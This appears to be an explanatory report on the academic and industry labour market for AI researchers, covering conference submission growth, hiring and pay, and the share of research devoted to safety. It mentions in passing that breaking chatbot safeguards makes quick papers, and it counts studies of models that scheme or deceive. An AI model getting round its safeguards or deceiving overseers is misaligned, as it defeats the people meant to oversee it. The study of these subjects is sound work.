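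In a separate survey experiment, 309 structural biologists were asked to imagine a project. Those told that a rival team was probably working on it expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, a drop of 3.4 percent on an index of six. Researchers in nine other fields mostly answered the same way, though fewer than a tenth of the scientists contacted replied, and none of the fields was computing.

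Hill and Stein argue that competition makes papers worse only if researchers agree on which projects are promising, lose something by finishing second, and do better work when they take longer. Machine learning researchers often agree on what is promising because many of them work on the same benchmarks. They probably lose less by finishing second, since a conference can accept two similar papers in the same year. More time would usually let them run more comparisons, but mistakes may be easier to fix than in biology, because rerunning shared code takes less work than growing a new protein crystal. Competition therefore probably makes machine learning papers worse too, but the size of the effect could be quite different from that in biology.

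The link to admissions is even weaker, because Hill and Stein studied races to publish rather than competition for places. A student who needs a paper before applications close in December is in a hurry even if nobody else is working on the same problem.

### More papers than reviewers can handle

The main research track at NeurIPS received 75 percent more papers in 2025 than in 2023 (Goldman, 2026). Submissions to other conferences have since grown even faster. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), is the source of the figures for ICLR. Authors submitted their papers for the 2027 conferences in 2026.

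| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 12,343 | 15,671 | 21,575 | | |
| ICLR | | | about 12,000 | about 20,000 | about 60,000 |
| STOC | | | about 800 | about 800 | 1,665 |

Competition for places and jobs is only one cause of the growth in paper submissions. The organisers of ICLR note that much of the growth came before AI tools could do much of the research, when the field was attracting more people. Those tools have now made papers far easier to produce, and the organisers believe that tighter job markets push both newcomers and established researchers to use them to produce more papers. The organisers see the submissions, but they have not measured how much of the growth comes from job pressure.

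At ICLR 2026, about 20 percent of submissions had no author with enough experience to serve as a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and reviewers accepted the others at about half the usual rate, though some were excellent.

The best-known case of mass production is Algoverse, a company founded by Kevin Zhu, a recent Berkeley graduate. High school and college students pay it $3,325 for a 12-week online course and are expected to submit work to an AI conference during the course. Landymore's *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*, which draws on a Guardian investigation, reports that Zhu claimed 113 papers in 2025, many with these students as co-authors, and that 89 were due to appear at NeurIPS. Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and argued that nobody could contribute meaningfully to so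 many. Zhu would neither confirm nor deny that AI had written them, but said his teams used "standard productivity tools", including spellcheckers and sometimes language models to edit the text.

Farid's doubts about Zhu's own contribution seem reasonable, since 113 papers is about one every three days. The students' work could still have value, because each of them may have spent three months on a single paper. Landymore's count doesn't separate the main NeurIPS programme from its workshops, where it is usually easier to get a paper accepted. It is unclear whether an Algoverse paper helps anyone get into a PhD programme, particularly if professors ask what the applicant did. Still, the fee shows that some families will pay thousands of dollars for a chance at the credential.

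Reviewers under this load miss errors. Goldman reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found invented references in at least 53. A false reference means that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked it, though, as the NeurIPS board replied, it does not necessarily invalidate the paper's content.

STOC's committee worries that even a correct and important paper may now be weak evidence of its author's ability, because AI tools help people solve important open problems without understanding them. Professors and employers who use papers to choose people can no longer rely on them as they used to.

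### Limits on how much counts

STOC 2027 allows each author at most five submissions. Authors must put their names on their papers, post them publicly and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and received 1,665. Submissions still doubled, though the limit may have kept them from rising further.

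ICLR set a limit of 20 papers per author, and a limit of one for papers with no author qualified to review. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, set its limit at 12. The online repository arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, targeted carelessness rather than volume, announcing in May 2026 one-year bans for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI output in a paper (Maruccia, 2026).

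These limits have little effect on competition among PhD applicants. Even before ICLR set its limit, fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers to its 2026 conference, and an applicant trying to get from no papers to two would not reach a limit of five.

A proposal from a group of theory faculty would change the competition more directly. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, describes it in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). Hiring committees would consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, plus any earlier ones, and would test whether the candidate understands them. Candidates would have no reason to rush out a fourth recent paper, and would compete instead on the quality of their three. The proposal concerns academic jobs, so it would affect a PhD applicant with one paper only if admissions committees also began testing whether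 applicants understand their work.

### Who can't compete, and which questions lose

When professors expect research experience before admission, applicants have to get it first. Dettmers extended his master's degree by a year for research internships, and believes the top programmes would otherwise have rejected him. Applications alone can cost up to $1,000. Someone who needs a salary straight after a first degree may never apply, and so won't appear in admissions statistics.

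Contacts matter at least as much. Dettmers ranks personal connections, typically a letter from someone a possible adviser knows, above everything else for getting into a top programme. Krishnamurthi explains that courses with the same name can be much harder at one university than another, so professors give more weight to praise from a colleague whose standards they know. He advises students from little-known universities to start somewhere less competitive and move up later. This reliance on contacts probably affects applicants from abroad most.

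ICLR's rule for newcomers could add to the advantage of being well connected, because a student with an experienced co-author is exempt from the one-paper limit. The organisers admit that this exemption could tempt senior researchers to put their names on work they didn't do.

The competition to publish papers therefore probably keeps out able people with little money or few contacts. The evidence is again the experience of one applicant and one professor, so we don't know how many people this affects. Dropping papers as a criterion might not help them, because professors would probably rely more on recommendation letters and famous universities. A good paper is one of the few ways a student from an unknown university can show their ability.

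Competition probably also affects which questions students take on. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that people who want to work on hard, slow problems may fail to get jobs when committees reward publication volume, but they did not simulate this. A student with a year to produce a paper has reason to choose something that will work within a year. Krishnamurthi observes that popular areas of computing rarely stay popular for more than five to seven years, about the length of a PhD, so a student who chooses a popular area may graduate just as interest in it fades.

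Some safety research does well under these conditions, such as finding a new way to make a chatbot ignore its safeguards, which can become a paper in a few months. Showing that a safeguard holds up takes much longer, because the researcher has to try a wide range of attacks, and all of them may fail. If reviewers treat such results as journals do in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a student who spends two years failing to break a good safeguard will have no papers from that work to show an admissions committee, and may be competing with a classmate who published four papers by breaking weak ones.

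## The companies' race for researchers

A good conference paper attracts employers as well as professors, and those employers also hire professors. Computer scientists were already worried about this around 1980, when American companies were hiring computing professors and new PhDs faster than universities could replace them. In 1981 Peter Denning, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, called it "eating our seed corn", where seed corn is the part of a harvest that a farmer keeps to plant the next year. When a company hires a professor, the field loses the researchers that professor would have trained.

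Universities lacked the equipment for experimental research, according to a 1979 report to the National Science Foundation, so people who wanted to build large systems had good reason besides pay to join companies. The foundation responded by paying for laboratories in selected departments and for CSNET, a network that connected computing departments. American universities awarded roughly 250 computing doctorates a year around 1980 and about 1,000 a year by the early 1990s, when some new PhDs were struggling to find academic posts. Between those dates, many departments that were short of teachers restricted who could study computing.

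The field recovered in about a decade. Closing the equipment gap with grants would be harder today, because training a single frontier model costs $100 million or more, according to recruiters quoted in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026).

### Two decades of moves

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the modern race. It follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. Earlier studies mostly used researchers' papers to identify their employers, so they lost track of anyone who stopped publishing. This study links the papers to US Census Bureau job records, which continue after a researcher's last paper.

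For each author, the study searched Census records for people of that name within 50 miles of the author's institution. There were often several, so it kept the one the institution had employed within two years of the paper. This matched 63 percent of author-paper pairs. The study counted anyone who published mostly on AI, or on a related subject such as computer vision or data science, as an AI researcher.

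| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry | 48% | 68% |
| Median age, industry | 39 | 37 |
| Median age, academia | 42 | 42 |
| Women, industry | 19% | 23% |
| Women, academia | 16% | 29% |
| Born in the US, industry | 51% | 45% |
| Top 1% pay, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1% pay, academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The industry share is for 2001 and 2019, the birthplace figures compare 2001–2010 with 2011–2021, and pay is in 2015 dollars. Between the two periods, industry gained about 4,300 AI researchers born in the US, 2,300 born in China and 1,200 born in India. The US-born share of industry researchers still fell, because the number born elsewhere grew by a larger percentage.

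Women's share of the top tenth of earners rose only from 11 to 12 percent in industry, but from 8 to 18 percent in academia. From 2011 to 2021, women in industry earned about 28 percent less than men on average.

The pay of the top 1 percent is a poor guide to what most researchers earn. In the same decade, average pay in industry, calculated to give little weight to extreme salaries, was about $158,000 for men and $113,000 for women. Average academic pay fell by 22 percent after inflation, but Akcigit and colleagues think this is partly because PhD students and part-time teachers made up a growing share of the academics in their data.

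By the early 2020s, 3.4 percent of academic AI researchers were moving to industry each year, up from 2.2 percent about a decade earlier. Among those under 40 the rate was 6.6 percent, six times the rate for older researchers. About 70 percent of those who left were still in industry five years later. After 2017, moves by younger researchers to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose sharply, while moves to other companies stayed flat. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may come from Google joining the group of older companies.

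### What happens to their papers

To measure how a move to industry changes a researcher's output, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with others of the same age and in the same field who moved between academic jobs in the same year. The second group's output provides an estimate of what the leavers would have done at a university. Academics who never change jobs would make a poor comparison, because people who move may be more ambitious or less settled.

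Three years after moving, relative to the comparison group, those who joined industry published 65 percent fewer papers a year, were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, and earned 63 percent more. Their patents rose by 530 percent, from an average of only 0.06 a year to about 0.4.

Before leaving for companies, the researchers published 2.1 papers a year, compared with 3.4 in the comparison group, and earned over a third less, so many were probably students or postdocs. The two groups' output had followed parallel trends until then, which makes the comparison more credible. Still, some people may have left because they were tired of writing papers, and they would have published less at a university too. The figures also exclude anyone who returned to academia within four years.

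The job records end in 2021, and the comparison of output covers only job moves up to 2018. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the study can't show what happened once language models became products. It also excludes company researchers who have never published a paper.

### The most cited leave first

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, to study which AI researchers leave academia for industry. Young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to move, and large technology companies were the main destination. After moving, researchers tended to publish papers that were less novel and had less impact.

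Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, report a widely repeated result from this study, that some young researchers were 100 times more likely than certain older ones to move to industry the following year. The figure comes from a statistical model and compares two extreme profiles: a researcher about five years into a career whose work is among the most cited, and a ten-year veteran with average citations. If the veteran had a 0.05 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the younger researcher's chance would be only 5 percent. The sixfold gap between researchers under and over 40 is a better guide to the effect of age alone.

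Companies probably find researchers partly through their papers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Acceptance involves a good deal of luck. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a second set of reviewers rejected 60 percent of the papers that the first set had accepted. Miserocchi and colleagues could therefore compare accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar review scores, backgrounds and job histories.

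Among authors who didn't already work at one of six large technology companies, an accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Male students became more likely to join the six companies, while female students became more likely to get a permanent-track academic post. It's unclear from the study whether employers treated men and women differently or men and women wanted different jobs.

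### Pay since ChatGPT

For the years since 2021, nobody has published payroll data like the Census records, so the evidence on pay comes from press reports, recruiters and a few company accounts.

The best-known figure, $100 million, dates from the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff bonuses of that size and nobody had yet accepted, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the offers were real, 宁 reports, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. All three could be right, since the offers may not have led to payments, and the $100 million may have been a total paid over several years rather than a signing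 bonus. Meta also reportedly offered one start-up founder $250 million over four years.

Company accounts provide firmer evidence of pay. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and reported £87 million in wages and £168 million in shares. Including pensions and benefits, that is about £2.3 million per employee, more than double the 2024 figure. Xataka notes that the office also employs sales and government-affairs staff, and that the best packages reportedly go to researchers who build the leading models. A typical employee there may well have received much less than the average. Across the whole company, though, about 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in shares, or about $6 billion in total, so large awards probably went to far more than a few top researchers.

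In China, recruiters and employees quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describe a steep pyramid of annual pay:

- A few people on each company's model team get more than 100 million yuan, or about $14 million.
- Another 10 to 20 people at each large company get more than 10 million yuan.
- Several dozen of the most sought-after new graduates at each company get 5 million yuan or more.
- Ordinary researchers, by far the largest group, get 2 to 3 million yuan, or roughly $280,000 to $420,000.

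Estimates of the highest pay are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top packages at 20 million yuan, a fifth of the other estimate. The financial accounts of MiniMax, a listed company, suggest average pay of about $203,000 in 2025, according to 世界新聞網's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*. OpenAI advertises base salaries of $250,000 to $445,000, excluding shares.

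### Poaching and the hiring of start-up teams

Money doesn't keep researchers at a company for long. By one count in 宁, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. In the same count, researchers at Anthropic had a median stay of only 0.8 years, but that is weak evidence about their loyalty. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent, so at least three in five had joined within the past year, and the median would have been under a year even if nobody had left.

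In China, ByteDance's model-building team, Seed, lost nearly 70 technical specialists in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent, ChinaTechNews reports. Seed also recruits in California, where it reportedly tries to offer 50 percent more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Most researchers there still seem to prefer American employers, and some senior Meta engineers may accept a more junior post at Anthropic to work on frontier models. 世界新聞網 cites a Carnegie China study in which the United States had a net gain of 2,145 AI researchers in 2025 and China had a net loss of 1,729.

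Companies also hire whole teams from start-ups. In an "acquihire", a company buys a small firm, often a struggling one, mainly for its staff. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review* describes how this developed into the "reverse acquihire", in which a company hires the people it wants without buying the firm. Ordinary employees' share options may then be worth nothing, because nobody has bought the firm.

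Google's deal with the chatbot start-up Character.AI shows the cost and risk of competing for researchers. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later, in June 2026. The next day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, announced that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026).

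### The professors who go

The first famous deals of this kind left more with the universities. In 2013, Google bought a three-person company from Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students after bids had reached $44 million. Hinton kept his chair at Toronto, and Google gave $600,000 to his research group there. A year later, according to 이's *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, Google DeepMind hired seven founders of two Oxford start-ups, and three professors among them kept joint posts. Professors quoted in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether such joint posts had since become rarer. Census data show that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose slightly up to 2021.

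By July 2026, *The Atlantic* had found more than 80 current or former professors at four AI companies, a figure that TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) describes as probably too low. They include philosophers, physicists and economists. Universities have cancelled courses because they had no one to teach them.

Losing eighty professors is a small loss to the field. Even if each had supervised six computing PhD students at a time, each for six years, their departure would remove about 80 new places a year, compared with about 3,100 new students at the American and Canadian departments that reported in 2025. But the losses are concentrated in a few strong departments, and a student whose adviser leaves midway through a thesis can't easily replace them. Miserocchi and colleagues cite research by Gofman and Jin, who found that students started fewer companies after AI professors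 left their universities.

Some of the departing professors have only taken leave. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, said professors would ideally spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to their students. But he expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because they would find it hard to give up a company's resources and return to a poorly equipped laboratory (张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*).

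### Do companies hoard researchers?

A company might also pay for a researcher it doesn't need, to keep her away from a rival. Shaolong Wu of Harvard Business School and Zefan Qian of Georgetown have built an economic model of this "talent hoarding". Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All* describes and criticises their model. In the model, top researchers are scarce, so when a dominant company hires one, fewer are left for its challengers. This protects the company's profits, but society loses whatever the researcher would have discovered elsewhere.

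An incumbent may have reason to outbid a challenger for a researcher even if it has no work for her. Suppose that hiring her would give the challenger a 10 percent chance of launching a rival product. The product would reduce the incumbent's profit by $600 million and earn the challenger $300 million, with much of the difference going to customers through lower prices. The challenger should then pay at most $30 million for her, while the incumbent should pay up to $60 million to keep the challenger from hiring her.

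This explains high bids better than it explains idleness. The incumbent gains from any useful work the researcher does once it is paying her, unless that work would undercut its own products. A hoarded researcher is therefore more likely to be working on a minor project than to be idle.

Wu and Qian tested the idea using a Supreme Court decision that weakened software patents. A company with less patent protection would have more reason to keep skilled employees from joining imitators, and one group of software companies did retain more skilled employees after the ruling. *Truth on the Market* replies that the data show only this increase in retention. It argues that the idle researchers, excluded rivals and lost discoveries come from the model's assumptions, and that a well-managed company would also try to keep its best people when patents stopped protecting their work. The blog belongs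 to a think tank that is generally sceptical of antitrust action, but the criticism is sound.

Other evidence is mixed. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone* (2023) summarises research on American inventors in general. Those hired by large established firms earned 12.6 percent more than those hired by young firms, and their innovative output fell by 6 to 11 percent. Large firms would produce that pattern if they hoarded inventors, but also if they were slow to make decisions.

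Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, found that the 10 percent of companies that hired the most AI workers received 73 percent of the AI workers who changed employers in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. But in the United States, about 27 percent of the companies at the centre of AI hiring dropped out of that group each year, compared with about 10 percent for other kinds of work, so any attempt by incumbents to shut out challengers by hoarding AI workers was not very successful.

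Garden leave is the clearest case of paid idleness. An employee who has resigned stays on the payroll for a fixed period and can't start work for a competitor. Google DeepMind's British researchers reportedly face six months to a year of it, according to The State of AI. Companies have a reason to want this even if they aren't trying to hoard researchers, because researchers carry unpublished knowledge of how to train a model, such as how to mix the data and which approaches failed. Chinese recruiters say that rivals hire people largely to get these "recipes".

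Wu and Qian want limits on garden leave, among other changes. The case for limits doesn't depend on their model, because a year of a researcher's work is lost whatever the employer's motive. It is harder to say how much less companies would invest in new methods if departing staff could take those methods to a competitor the next day.

### The case against very high pay

Sanders and Schneier object to extreme salaries even when the researchers are fully employed. They argue that companies have adopted the old software legend of the engineer worth ten ordinary ones, although large teams do most important science. Papers by larger teams have more impact on average, and projects such as the detection of gravitational waves needed hundreds or thousands of people. They think the money spent on one star would do more good in an institution that outlasts any individual. They also fear that universities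 will lose people who follow their curiosity and can criticise companies from outside.

They want universities to do the opposite of the companies by raising the pay of PhD students and postdocs, limiting the growth of star professors' salaries, and rewarding public work such as advising governments or maintaining free software. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with open code and data.

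The evidence on teams doesn't show that companies are overpaying, because a few people on a large team can still make very valuable decisions. If a training run costs $100 million and a researcher finds a way to cut the computing by a tenth, she saves $10 million on that run alone. Sanders and Schneier have a stronger argument about science as a whole, because a salary can be profitable for the company and still leave the public worse off if the researcher stops publishing and teaching.

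Sanders and Schneier's plan for universities depends on researchers accepting less money in return for freedom. Some do, and Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20 percent lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), academics explain why they stayed out of the companies.

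But 20 percent is small compared with the pay gap between universities and companies. An academic who moved to industry earned 63 percent more than a similar one who changed universities, so giving up 20 percent of the industry salary would still leave her about 30 percent better off. At the threshold of the top 1 percent, industry paid five times as much. Universities also offer tenure and a free choice of research questions, and the 20 percent doesn't include their value. Even so, capping star professors' pay would probably push some of them towards companies. Higher stipends look safer, since they would help students who can't afford a PhD without giving any professor a reason to leave.

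### Do researchers achieve more at companies?

The strongest argument for letting researchers leave universities is that many of them can do better work at a company. Academic laboratories independently developed about 65 percent of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10 percent in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Google researchers invented the transformer and published it for anyone to use, and Google DeepMind produced AlphaFold. A university could hardly have given the AlphaFold team the same computing power and engineering support.

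The publication records partly support this argument. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the six large companies with those who took permanent-track academic posts. Five years later, the company researchers' output of AI papers had fallen by about 46 percent relative to the academics'. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year go unwritten or unpublished as a result. Yet the company researchers produced more AI papers in the most-cited tenth.

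Jurowetzki and colleagues found the opposite for impact. An earlier study by Jurowetzki and others, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found that moving to industry raised citations only temporarily. Both results may be correct, because the studies cover different people and measure success differently. Six rich companies could help the researchers they hire even if the average move to industry does not. Companies also choose what to publish, which could raise the average quality of their published papers.

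Citation counts leave out work that companies don't publish, which may be their most valuable work. An unpublished training method can improve a product used by millions of people, but it helps other researchers much less, because they can't check it, build on it or teach it.

Some safety research may be practical only at a company. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind because frontier safety research needed data, computing power and a budget that she couldn't get at a university. If she is right, keeping all safety researchers at universities would protect their independence but leave them unable to run some of the most important experiments.

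## How the competition changes what is studied

A company that hires a researcher also gains a say in what she works on. The job market can change what a field studies in four ways: students choose topics that employers want, supervisors move to topics that bring grants and computing power, companies keep results private, and critics leave the institutions that protected them. Each is easy to confuse with ordinary changes in scientific fashion, so each needs its own kind of evidence.

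### Four ways to change a subject

A student who hopes to work at a frontier company has good reason to write a thesis on language models rather than databases. But a breakthrough makes a subject more interesting as well as better paid, so counting theses on language models isn't enough to show that jobs drive such choices. To show that, someone would have to track how many students chose an area before and after employers suddenly started or stopped hiring in it, and compare the change with that in areas where hiring stayed steady.

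Supervisors need money and hardware, so what their students study may depend on funders, including companies. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The programme included one-year fellowships for graduate students, with a $75,000 stipend, two and a half times what a typical American computing department paid. A good test of funders' influence would compare professors who narrowly won a grant or computing time with those who narrowly missed out, and see whose students moved towards the funder's subjects.

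Secrecy can narrow the range of published research even if nobody changes what they work on. If a company publishes its studies of how models work internally but withholds its studies of how models persuade people, outsiders may not know that the persuasion research exists. Proving that a company withholds studies selectively would require a list of its finished studies to compare with its published ones. A drop in the number of papers is weaker evidence, since researchers who join companies publish less partly because they are building products.

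Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found signs that leading companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, but also that it has shifted from pure research to its Gemini products. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), wrote when he left in October 2024 that a company could reasonably restrict some publishing, but that the constraints at OpenAI had become too much for him.

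Tenure protects professors who criticise powerful companies, but they lose that protection if they resign to join one. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) want universities to act as a counterweight to private interests. That is harder if the universities' best-informed critics leave. Showing that hiring silences critics would require comparing their public statements before and after they moved, and checking whether similar critics who stayed changed over the same period. Even if those who moved became less critical, some may have changed their minds after seeing a company from the inside.

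### Who moves into AI

The largest recent study of researchers changing subject is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, by Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026). They used 184 topic labels from the OpenAlex database to sort 7.2 million computing papers from 1990 to 2025 into AI, systems (including networks, security and databases) and theory. For each year in which an author published, they assigned the author to the subfield of most of their papers that year. They counted a move when an author's subfield changed from one publishing year to the next.

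Authors moved between the three subfields 918,862 times over 36 years, and 53.81 percent of the moves ended in AI. With only three subfields, a large one will always receive many of the moves. But AI also gained more moves than it lost. About 494,000 moves went into AI, and at most the remaining 424,000 went out of it, so its net gain was at least 70,000 moves, though one person may account for several of them.

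Lu and colleagues found that researchers were most likely to move into AI about 32 years after their first paper. Someone at that stage is probably in their fifties. The study describes the typical mover as mid-career and gives the peak as "age 31.8", but its supplement defines age as years since a researcher's first paper. The estimates imply that the odds of moving at the peak are about three times those of an otherwise similar new author. The odds also rose with the number of publications, peaking at the 82nd percentile, and with citations, all the way to the most cited researchers.

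These results provide little evidence about doctoral students, because a student who starts in AI has no earlier subfield to leave. The study also has no data on pay or job offers. It may count a networking researcher who starts using neural networks as having moved into AI, even if she is still working on the same networking problem. And since safety and capabilities research both fall mostly under AI, the study can't detect moves between them.

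### Has AI research narrowed?

Researchers were worried that AI research was narrowing well before ChatGPT was released. Klinger and colleagues (2020) found that it was concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially when companies took part, according to a summary in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) documented how companies took over building large models. They also reported that 38 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had a company author in 2020, up from 22 percent in 2000.

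Newer data confirm that research has become more concentrated, but the start date differs between studies. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and approaches 1 when one topic has all the papers. The coefficient fell until about 2012, when deep learning took off, and then rose. Lu and colleagues applied the same measure to keywords from all of computing. Their coefficient stayed flat until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computing papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent.

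Competition for staff may have contributed, but a breakthrough can have similar effects without it. Lu and colleagues also tracked new ideas, defined as nouns that had begun to appear regularly in papers. In computing, new ideas surged after each breakthrough and then became rarer. They found the same pattern in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, an imaging method that was developed in academic laboratories.

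Peer review could narrow the field further. Several conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated such a rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the rest. Accepted papers clustered more around the interests of those five as the rule became stronger. But the simulated reviewers marked a paper down far more heavily for differing from their own interests than for poor quality, so the simulation shows only that such a rule could have this effect.

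The focus on language models has led more people to work on some questions that matter for safety. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) analysed more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences and found that the number of papers on preference alignment, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, had passed 200 a year by 2025. However, much of that work also makes products better.

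### How much AI research is about safety

The best recent count of safety papers at major conferences is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. It defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). By a similar definition, safety made up about 8 percent of papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026.

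A broader definition can double the share. Silva counted 20,160 papers in 2025, including 1,213 on AI ethics, such as discrimination and loss of privacy:

- Narrow definition: 1,282 ÷ 20,160 = 6.4 percent.
- Safety and ethics together: (1,282 + 1,213) ÷ 20,160 = 12.4 percent.

Including work on ordinary reliability, such as a vision system that still works in fog, would raise the share further. Researchers disagree widely about what counts as safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used keywords to label 1,882 of the same papers as safety, but Silva's first round of classification put only 27 percent of them in that category and most of the others under reliability or general machine learning.

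The choice of papers to compare against matters just as much. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, only about 2 percent of AI research. ETO defines safety research broadly, as research to ensure that AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real use, including work on robustness, explainability and bias. The share is still low because ETO compares safety articles with all English-language AI research, including a vast number of papers on uses such as medicine.

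ETO's newer data suggest that about 3 percent of AI articles are about safety. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the worldwide total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. ETO has improved its database, so the increase from 2 to 3 percent may not be real growth.

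| Source | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All English-language AI research, 2018–2023 | Systems work as intended with little harm | About 2% |
| ETO, calculated | The same, 2019–2024 | The same | About 3% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | Misalignment, misuse and catastrophe in highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from six US universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Making models safer or more reliable | 12% |
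| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies, same period | The same | 16% |

Safety research grew without displacing ethics research, which stayed between 5 and 7 percent of all papers in Silva's count. However, the share of ethics papers at the general machine learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025.

Safety researchers study some subjects far more than others. Silva counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, and 72 percent were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or controlling models that might be untrustworthy. Silva left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on these four subjects.

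There were about six papers on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason, in 2020 and eight in 2025. Silva describes the subject as having almost disappeared, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the rest of the field grew.

Silva also argues that safety research neglects harm to people. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention such harm, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Part of this gap comes from the coding rules, which did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. Silva's evidence on race is stronger. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, although the definition assigns most research on social bias to ethics.

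### Safety subjects at companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six leading American universities. They split credit for a paper among its authors' institutions. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities gave more attention to ethics and bias.

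Strauss and colleagues also searched for keywords on risks that arise once people are using a system. They found such words in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks. Converting their counts to rates gives a more mixed result:

| Subject | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
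| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
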